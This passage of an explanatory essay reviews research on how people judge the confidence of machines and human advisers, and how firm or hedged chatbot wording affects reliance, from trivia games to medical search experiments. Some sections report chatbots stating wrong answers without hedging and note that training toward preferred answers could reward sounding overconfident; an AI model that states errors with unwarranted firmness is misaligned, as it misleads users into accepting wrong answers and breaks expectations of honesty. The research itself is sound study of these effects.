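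The study's 57 participants first watched two algorithms look for the stripes, and saw after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then watched more choices by both, mixed together and without feedback. The two algorithms now followed the same rules, and each was right about 65% of the time. Participants still gave the one with the better earlier record an average confidence rating of 58.9, against 55.1 for the other.

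The later behaviour was the same, so the earlier record must explain the difference in perceived confidence. Believing that a machine is accurate can therefore make it seem more confident. Similarly, the chatbot's good advice about the boiler could make its answer about the wall seem more confident, even if the wording were no firmer.

The same belief may not explain the whole gap between machines and people. Both agents in the seventh experiment were algorithms, and the gap of 3.8 points between them was less than half the gap between the robot and the person. Observers might also attribute confidence to machines because they think machines follow logical steps without a person's doubts. Colombatto and Fleming mention this possibility, but suspect that it matters only because people expect logical reasoning to be more accurate.

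The participants in the seventh experiment were not being unreasonable either. They had no reason to think that the algorithms had changed, and a system that has been right more often usually has better grounds for confidence. They mistakenly relied on an outdated record, which is easier to excuse than assuming that a robot is surer than a person before seeing either of them at work.

Observers in the first experiment seemed to start with an assumption of that kind and then revise it. The gap between their confidence ratings for the robot and the person was widest at the start and narrowed as they saw more choices, especially if they had watched the person first. This would be expected if the robot turned out to be less impressive than they had imagined. Participants also received a score after every eleven choices for how accurately they had estimated the agent's confidence, which might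 have led them to lower their ratings of the robot. Colombatto and Fleming doubt this, because participants could not tell from the score whether their estimates were too high or too low. The illusion was weaker by the end of the experiment but had not disappeared.

### A study without chatbots

In all seven experiments, participants saw which option an agent had chosen and how long it took. The researchers described the machine only as a robot or a computer algorithm, and no participant read anything written by a chatbot.

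Several news accounts wrongly described the study as being about AI-generated text. According to Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026), the study found that users rate responses from ChatGPT or Gemini as more credible than identical human ones, mainly because of the chatbots' "linguistic self-assurance". Digital Citizen's *People may trust AI too much because it sounds confident* lists "polished wording" among the things participants noticed. The headline of HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* refers to "smooth-talking AI", although the article quotes Colombatto's accurate description of people watching humans or AI systems make decisions. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch's *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) is a separate study that does involve AI-generated text, and it concerns people's confidence in themselves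 and in the AI.

The machine seemed surer than the person even though the experiments involved no wording, so confident wording can't have caused the illusion. A chatbot may therefore seem surer than a human adviser before the reader reaches any confident or cautious wording. The experiments do not show how hedging would change this. A hedge might cancel the effect, or readers might discount the hedge because they expect a machine to have the answer.

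It is also unclear how far the result applies to today's chatbots. The samples were small, from 52 to 113 people recruited online. The researchers registered the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, and people who have since used chatbots every day may expect different things from a machine.

### Fast answers from chatbots

In the first experiment, speed affected how confident both agents seemed, and the effect was slightly larger for the robot. A quick answer from a person can be a real sign of confidence. But a chatbot's speed also depends on how busy the provider's servers are and whether the provider has stored an earlier answer to the same question, neither of which is related to doubt.

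Earlier research on algorithms also found that people prefer speed. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow algorithmic predictions less accurate and relied on them less. People think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't see a longer wait as a sign of a better prediction.

Written answers seem to work differently. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, had 240 people use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a distracted colleague. They delayed the first word of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, and less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Participants often took a delay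 to mean the AI was deliberating, but the longer waits frustrated some of them or made them doubt its reliability.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect of how an answer appears on the screen. They used votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better answer. When a chatbot had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the chatbot wrote it, or showed the stored answer all at once. The 265 texts that the site showed both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors also called them incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

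The gradual display seems to matter more than the wait. Among answers that appeared gradually, those slowed by busy servers did not do detectably better or worse in the votes. Neither study measured how confident the chatbot seemed, so they do not contradict Colombatto and Fleming. A reader may think that a chatbot that replies instantly is sure of its answer and has not thought much about the question. Choosing between two squares seems to need little thought, so a fast choice suggests confidence without suggesting carelessness.

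## Confident and cautious human advisers

Observers in Colombatto and Fleming's study could judge an agent's confidence only from its choices and its speed. Human advisers usually state their confidence in words or numbers, and psychologists studied how this affects listeners long before chatbots existed.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme adviser was overconfident. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, explain that the two always predicted the same direction and were right on 18 of 24 occasions. The extreme adviser was 15 percentage points more confident, so if the moderate adviser put the chance of a rise at 65%, the extreme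 adviser put it at 80%.

Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. The adviser's confidence made them think that he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone attributed the preference to the confidence heuristic.

They considered another explanation, that extreme judgements are easier to tell apart. Suppose the moderate adviser was always 75% sure and the extreme one 90% sure. The extreme adviser would be closer to the truth on the 18 correct predictions, and the moderate adviser on the 6 wrong ones. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so large misses count heavily. The extreme adviser does slightly worse by that rule, with 5.04 penalty points against 4.5. But a student who compared the two one stock at a time would still favour the extreme adviser three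 times out of four.

The third experiment suggested that the preference was stronger among students who enjoy thinking, so it does not seem to come from a dislike of thinking. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found the opposite pattern using the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the outcome was certain. The findings may differ because enjoying thinking and doubting one's first answer are different traits.

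### From knowledge to persuasion

In 1995, Thomas and McFadyen used game theory to describe a confidence heuristic. They assumed that people express more confidence when they have better information, and that listeners find confident claims more persuasive. Two people with a common goal can then follow whichever of them knows more, even if neither can put the evidence into words. The argument fails when their interests differ. A used-car dealer may know far more than the customer, but has a reason to sound sure whatever the car's condition.

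Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the suspect that the partner could not see. On the key trials, one student's likeness was good and the other's resembled nobody in particular. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

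The second and third experiments used an easier task, in which students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner saw a third shape that was clearly closer to one of the two, and the other saw one halfway between them in size.

| Experiment | Students | Task | Both chose the option the good evidence pointed to | Both chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Faces, nine options | 60.9% | 31.9% |
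| 2 | 82 | Shapes, two options | 85.8% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 78 | Shapes, in person or by instant message | 84.8% | 9.6% |

Discussion helped the partner with poor evidence. In a pilot study, people who saw only the poor likenesses chose the right face 7% of the time, compared with 60% for students who had talked to a better-informed partner. In all three experiments, those with good evidence reported more confidence than those with poor evidence (69.7 out of 100 against 57.2 in the first).

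It is less clear whether confidence itself persuaded students. The researchers varied confidence only indirectly, by varying the evidence, and students rated their confidence only after the discussion, when they had heard their partner's view. Better-informed partners could also give reasons, such as the shape of an ear, and in the third experiment they suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. Students who more often suggested an answer first were more persuasive, even when their evidence was poor. An early answer may signal confidence, or it may just give the pair something to agree on.

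The effect was about as strong over instant messages as in person, so it does not depend on tone of voice or eye contact. But the payment scheme encouraged students to defer, because those who had no idea of the answer earned nothing by refusing to agree. Someone who takes bad advice about a house or an illness suffers the consequences alone.

### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

According to the calibration hypothesis, people trust advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy, and confidence backfires once listeners learn that it was unjustified. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, reports two experiments on testimony. One set of materials, described in the British magazine *The Psychologist*, concerned a car accident. Participants at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident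 one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other about an accident. Neither the witnesses' confidence nor their accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The researchers think people use the confidence heuristic as a starting assumption, presuming that a speaker's confidence is justified until they get evidence about it.

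Price and Stone's students apparently did not give it up, although they saw how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues set out to explain the difference. In their first study, 184 people estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures and who named a ten-pound range. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. At the end they rated the adviser's credibility:

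| Adviser | Always right at first | Always wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones by a larger amount. It had no detectable effect on how far participants moved towards the advice. That distance depended on accuracy, with participants moving 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones. Perhaps they moved that far towards inaccurate advisers because they remembered that the adviser had seen a better picture.

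A second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out if the adviser was right. Some found out after every photograph, some never did, and others could give up one lottery ticket to find out. A photograph could earn them two tickets at most. The table shows the average weight of advice, where 1 means that participants adopted the advice completely.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
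|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference in how closely participants followed confident and unconfident advisers could have been due to chance. Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers much more closely, whether or not those advisers were right. But they rated confident advisers' credibility at only 3.54 on average, compared with 4.41 when participants could see that those advisers were accurate.

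When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, an adviser's confidence also discouraged them from checking the advice. 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. The homeowner with the cracked wall could similarly pay a surveyor to check the chatbot's answer. If she responds to a chatbot as these participants responded to people, a confident answer makes her less likely to do so.

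Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why Price and Stone's students were more forgiving. The students had no money at stake and made no predictions of their own, so they may have paid less attention to the results. Their two advisers were also right and wrong about the same stocks, and 15 points of extra confidence may have been too little for the students to notice as a fault.

### What a firm answer is worth

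Relying on confidence when nothing else is available is often sensible. How sensible depends on how often the adviser sounds firm when right and how often when wrong. Take two invented advisers, Dana and Eric, who are both right 70% of the time. Dana is firm in 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. Eric is firm in 95% of his right answers and 90% of his wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a firm answer is right:

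chance right if firm = (0.7 × firm rate when right) / (0.7 × firm rate when right + 0.3 × firm rate when wrong)

For Dana this is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.09), or about 86%. For Eric it is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.27), or about 71%. The same figures for a thousand answers from each are:

| Adviser | Firm and right | Firm and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 560 | 90 | 140 | 210 |
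| Eric | 665 | 270 | 35 | 30 |

A listener who knew only that Dana is right 70% of the time should become considerably more confident on hearing a firm answer from her, and should drop to 40% on hearing a hedge. A firm answer from Eric should raise the listener's confidence by only one percentage point. The difference arises because Dana is about 2.7 times as likely to be firm when she is right as when she is wrong, while Eric is only about 1.06 times as likely. Someone used to advisers like Dana would believe Eric's firm answers about 15 points too strongly, and could not detect the mistake from a single answer.

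People's confidence in a particular judgment can indicate how accurate it is. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed research on eyewitnesses and concluded that when police test a witness's memory properly, a first identification made with high confidence is surprisingly accurate, while one made with low confidence is prone to error. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, had 503 people judge whether news headlines were true. Participants who were confident about a particular headline were more likely to be right about it, but those with more general confidence in their abilities were less accurate. An adviser's confidence in a specific answer may therefore be a better sign of accuracy than their general confidence.

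Listeners seem to have some sense that an adviser's confidence is more informative when it varies. Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, and that this could hold even when the variation made them sound less confident on average. Variation is only a rough guide, since an adviser could hedge at random, but if an adviser always sounds certain, listeners can't learn what it means when the adviser doesn't hedge.

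### "I'm not sure" and "a 57% chance"

Advisers can express doubt about themselves or about the outcome. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons separated these two kinds of doubt in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, participants received advice based on betting markets, predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, and rated the advice. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's account of the studies, quotes the wording of the advice.

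Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began "I am not sure but", though they did not rate advisers lower for stating a probability. They rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" above the flat prediction that the Cubs would win, and they were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. More than four in five chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who gave flat predictions.

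The exception was "probably", which lowered ratings. It leaves the amount of doubt unclear, whereas a figure such as 57% suggests that the adviser has worked out the odds. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers benefit from sounding confident but not from claiming certainty they lack.

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 later studies, with 17,615 participants, that measured how much people followed such advice. Everyone read the same best guess, for instance that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, the people who saw a range followed the advice more, though the difference was not always statistically significant. In ten of the studies, the adviser was a statistical model. A range may make the adviser more believable, or it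 may show people that their own guess is far off.

These results come mostly from sport, where everyone knows that the favourite can lose, so a flat prediction may sound naive. The sports experiments cannot show how people respond to uncertainty about an existing fact, such as whether a crack in a wall is structural. If a builder says there is a 70% chance that the crack is harmless, the remaining 30% reflects what the builder does not know, and the homeowner may hear the estimate as "I'm not sure".

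Claiming certainty can also make a speaker seem less confident. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared plain statements with ones that included the word "certain", in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In the first, two men in a pub gave driving distances. One said that a town was 50 miles away, and the other said he was certain that another town was 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought the man who made the plain statement was more confident. People rarely say they are certain of something nobody would question, so the phrase can suggest that the matter is in dispute or that the speaker is relying on judgement. The effect depends on the setting. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies, "I am very confident that" improved an adviser's ratings.

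### Competition between advisers

If listeners reward confidence, advisers who depend on them have a reason to exaggerate it. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore studied this in experiments where advisers tried to sell their advice. Advisers competed for customers in the first experiment, and each had a single customer in the second. They were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

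Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reprints a 2009 New Scientist report, describes an experiment by Moore with such a market. Volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. This trend disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

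Sah and colleagues found that clear feedback removed most of the benefit of confidence, but each of their participants had only one adviser. When advisers compete for customers, one who honestly reports 60% confidence loses the sale to one who claims 90%, and may never build a track record. Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on customers, who reward confidence and do not penalise error enough. Training a chatbot towards the answers people prefer could create a similar incentive to sound confident.

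If advisers were overconfident only because clients rewarded it, they should become more cautious when clients punish it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this with 216 people who predicted whether ten stocks would end above or below a given price. Some predicted privately. Others advised a client, who saw how confident they were and then decided whether to pay for the prediction. The client was really an algorithm modelled on the choices of earlier participants. It favoured confidence in the first round, but afterwards each extra point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the adviser's odds of being hired next time by 5%.

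Across both groups, participants were 81% confident on average but right only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The advisers were more overconfident than the people who predicted privately, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap was still there in the tenth round. People who predicted privately became less overconfident after a mistake, while advisers showed no such change. The evidence for this difference is weak.

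Van Zant concludes that advisers inflate their confidence out of a habit of self-promotion, which they keep up even when it loses them work. The feedback was also inconsistent, since the algorithm sometimes hired an adviser after a confident error and sometimes passed over a cautious one. Advisers whose confident errors had most consistently lost them the next job were the only ones for whom it was unclear whether any extra overconfidence remained.

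## Firm and hedged wording in chatbot answers

In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, participants gave lower ratings to human advisers who began with "I am not sure but". A chatbot that opens with the same words may also lose some of its users' trust. This loss would be useful if users mainly trusted its wrong answers less, like Carla in the earlier example, who could tell good answers from bad. If they trusted its right answers less to the same degree, the hedge would only make them behave like Ben, who accepted half of all answers, good or bad.

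### Medical questions with an AI search engine

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Participants could use any source, including the internet. One group of 114 worked without AI. The others also saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional search engine called "AI System A". The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

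One group of 104 participants got only firm answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". For another 92, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the remaining 94, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

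| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 35.3% |

These figures are estimates from statistical models. For the group without AI, "agreed" means participants happened to give the answer the AI would have given.

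Compared with firm answers, doubt expressed in the first person lowered people's agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised their accuracy by 9. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from questions the AI got wrong. Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyze right and wrong AI answers separately, so this finding is weaker evidence than the overall result.

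Even hedges placed at random could help these participants, who could check the answers. In the group that saw first-person doubt, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google," one participant wrote. People who look a question up will tend to keep a right answer and drop a wrong one, so a hedge can improve accuracy just by leading them to check another source.

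Even so, people who saw first-person doubt went along with more than half of the wrong answers. The group without AI was at least as accurate as any group with it, and took about a minute and a half per question, while the group with firm answers took just over two minutes. These results are weak evidence about AI search in general, because the system in the experiment was right only half the time. But they do show how much people lost by skipping their own research. In the group without AI, 93% of answers involved an internet search, compared with 19% in the group with firm answers.

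### Doubt about the system or about the question

Each participant saw both hedged and unhedged answers. Those in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a clear difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a gap that chance could explain. First-person hedges had a larger effect than impersonal ones on the group as a whole, but a smaller effect on the answers that contained them.

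A likely reason is that first-person doubt also made people warier of the unhedged answers. When every answer was firm, participants agreed with 67.0% of the wrong ones. Among wrong answers that had no hedge, the impersonal group agreed with 67.2% and the first-person group with only 56.4%. Because "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, while "It's not clear" describes the evidence on one question, someone who reads "I'm not sure" in four answers out of eight may decide that the speaker is generally unreliable.

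Participants' own explanations fit this account. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 20.7% of those who saw the first-person version blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the impersonal version. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5) than those who saw firm answers (3.25) or impersonal doubt (3.36).

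Kim and colleagues offer another explanation, that first-person language strengthens the warning by engaging readers more. But if so, first-person language should also have had the stronger effect on the hedged answers themselves, and it did not. The advantage of "I'm not sure" is also less certain than it looks, because when the researchers compared the two hedged groups directly, they found a reliable difference only in willingness to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy.

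### Answers with no expression of confidence

Many chatbot answers contain neither "I'm certain" nor "I'm not sure". To find out how people treat such plain statements, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI agent called Marvin (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). For each of 106 questions, players saw only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", so they had to judge the hidden answer mostly by this wording. They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

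Players relied on the chatbot Marvin nearly 90% of the time when its reply began with an expression of certainty, and just as often when it began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A chatbot can therefore sound certain without claiming to be, as long as it doesn't express doubt.

Wording mattered more in the trivia game than it usually would, because players had almost no other information. In the medical experiment, where people could read the whole answer and look things up, a hedge lowered agreement by 6 to 14 points, a small fraction of the drop in the game.

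Zhou and colleagues also studied how people learn to judge the reliability of a system's wording. Three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, and this time they saw Marvin's full answer and got feedback on every decision. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead.

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions while wording was misleading | Good decisions once wording was reliable |
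|---|---|---|
| Firm when right, hedged when wrong throughout | – | 97% |
| Five wrong answers stated firmly in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers hedged in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

Players whose Marvin was reliable from the start soon followed nearly every firm answer and almost no hedged ones. Players who first saw five correct answers hedged needlessly recovered completely once the wording became reliable. Players who first saw five firm but wrong answers did not fully recover, even after 30 reliable rounds. They had followed those wrong answers 73% of the time, and they later relied on hedged answers slightly more often than other players did, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The firm errors seem to have made them doubt that Marvin's wording meant anything.

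These groups were small. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude careless ones, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found in *REL-A.I* (2024) that people can also interpret the same phrase differently depending on which system uses it. In a similar game, people played with two agents that both used moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's". One agent otherwise sounded very sure, and the other sounded doubtful. People relied less on "I believe it's" when it came from the agent that usually sounded sure, presumably because it sounded less sure than usual. They also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation, though the wording was no more confident. This fits the machine heuristic, since people expect computers to be good at arithmetic.

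### The same person in two languages

If people judge a hedge against what they are used to, its effect should vary between languages. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think" and "maybe", whereas English and French speakers more often choose moderately confident ones such as "I'm pretty sure".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the trivia game with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Everyone answered 30 questions in each of their two languages, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated firm and hedged openings in both.

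Participants relied on hedged answers about as often in French and German as in English, but more often in Japanese. Language models also hedge more in Japanese, as is customary in the language. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to include an expression of confidence, it hedged 59% of its answers in Japanese and only about 4% in English. But people discount hedges they hear all the time, so the extra hedges protect Japanese readers less than their number suggests.

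Custom cannot be the whole explanation, because participants also relied on more of the firm answers in Japanese (78.9%) than in English (66.3%), German (61.9%) or French (54.5%). They may have been more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese, regardless of how firm its answers were.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger to readers by multiplying the share of firm answers that were wrong by the share of firm answers that people relied on. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English (11.3% × 66.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (14.9% × 78.9%). These figures do not show that someone reading in Japanese would accept more wrong answers overall, because the calculation leaves out how common firm answers are in each language. It also leaves out hedged wrong answers, which Japanese readers relied on more.

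### Tone and the search for errors

Chatbots often explain how they reached an answer, and the explanation can also be firm or hedged. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture and short scenario, with an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, while the rest skipped a step, contradicted itself or contained an invented detail.

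The researchers then varied the tone by changing a few words. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident version used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they were to trust the system to make similar judgements.

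| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone made people less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement or trust. Many probably had their own view of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and "definitely" gave them no reason to change it.

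Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. That may be right, but the averages in the table seem to include sound explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Across all tones, people reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with a skipped step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. These average about 58%, well above the figure for any of the three tones. With the sound explanations included, where 15.5% of people reported an error, the average falls to about 48%, close to the figures in the table. So the confident tone may have made people worse at finding errors, or only less inclined to report them. The researchers do report that its effect was largest for skipped steps, the errors people found hardest to notice.

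Confident wording also had a larger effect than hedging. It lowered reports of errors by 6.5 points compared with the neutral version, while hedging raised them by 3.4. But in the trivia game, adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer made almost no difference. The results may differ because the neutral explanations contained words such as "likely" and "suggests", so they could be made firmer.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

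In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's suggestions. On eight of the puzzles, the system stated high confidence in right suggestions and low confidence in wrong ones, and seeing them raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others this pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Nobody told participants which puzzles were which. They seem to have favoured confident suggestions over tentative ones in both cases, which helped them much less when the system was confident in wrong suggestions.

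Low confidence also led many people to reject good advice. Fregosi and colleagues looked at participants who had first answered wrongly and then received a correct suggestion, and scored their tendency to keep the wrong answer. A score above 1 means that they kept the wrong answer more often than they accepted the correct one. The score was 0.53 when the system was highly confident, 1.44 when it was moderately confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident.

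A similar score describes participants who first answered correctly and then received a wrong suggestion. It was 0.46 with high confidence, 0.07 with moderate confidence and 0.14 with low confidence. High confidence misled more people, but all three scores are below 1, so most people who already had the right answer kept it. If confidence alone determined the score, the moderate-confidence score would fall between the other two, so the puzzles themselves must explain part of the pattern.

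An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the AI's wording while keeping its choices the same. The 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model had to find it among many similar ones and place it. The person could not see the model's board. Participants said whether they would accept each move. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

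| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because participants could compare it with the piece the person had asked for. The researchers then used the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell by another 21 points, and acceptance of right moves fell by only 5.

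No real chatbot has the answer key, so the researchers also tried a method that a real system could use. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and hedged the moves where it spread the probability across many pieces. This hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were little better than random. Participants' acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% without the hedge to 49% with it. Overall, participants who saw these hedges were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the description alone, and may have been worse.

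In the medical experiment, the group that saw first-person doubt answered 9 percentage points more of the questions correctly than the group that saw only firm answers. Poelitz and colleagues therefore misstate its main result when they cite it as evidence that hedging makes people accept less without making them more accurate. Their description does fairly describe the effect of a single hedge. In the first-person group, people were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of the others. In the group that saw impersonal doubt, the figures were 70.3% and 69.4%. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

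The two experiments conflict less once we consider whether participants could check the answers. Those with medical questions could search the internet, and random hedges may have helped by making them more careful in general. Those judging the puzzle moves had no other source, so a hedge could help them only by marking the errors. If hedges are unrelated to errors and the reader can't check the answer, hedging can only lower acceptance. The homeowner with the cracked wall falls between the two groups, because she can check the answer but has to pay a surveyor to do it.

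### How well real hedges track errors

Chatbots rarely hedge in ordinary use. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles and their publishers. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if all of those hedges were on wrong answers, almost nine in ten wrong answers had no hedge.

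Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how well hedges indicate errors in five publicly downloadable models. They asked each model 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, without asking how sure it was. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

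At these rates, a thousand answers would include about 443 wrong ones. A reader who rejected only the hedged answers would avoid 109 of the wrong ones but accept the other 334, and would also reject 62 right ones. The share of accepted answers that were right would rise from 56% to 60%. Errors would be rarer with ordinary questions, because half of the test questions lacked information that the model needed. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones. That difference could be due to chance, although the missing information should have made the models more tentative.

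## Long, fluent and conversational answers

When an answer contains no hedges, readers have to judge it by other features, such as its reasoning, length or style. These may be poor guides, because a chatbot can write orderly reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. They compared readers' confidence with the model's confidence, which researchers can measure because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. When the model picks one of four options, researchers can see the probability it gave each one. For questions without options, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and check the probability it gives to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see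 these figures.

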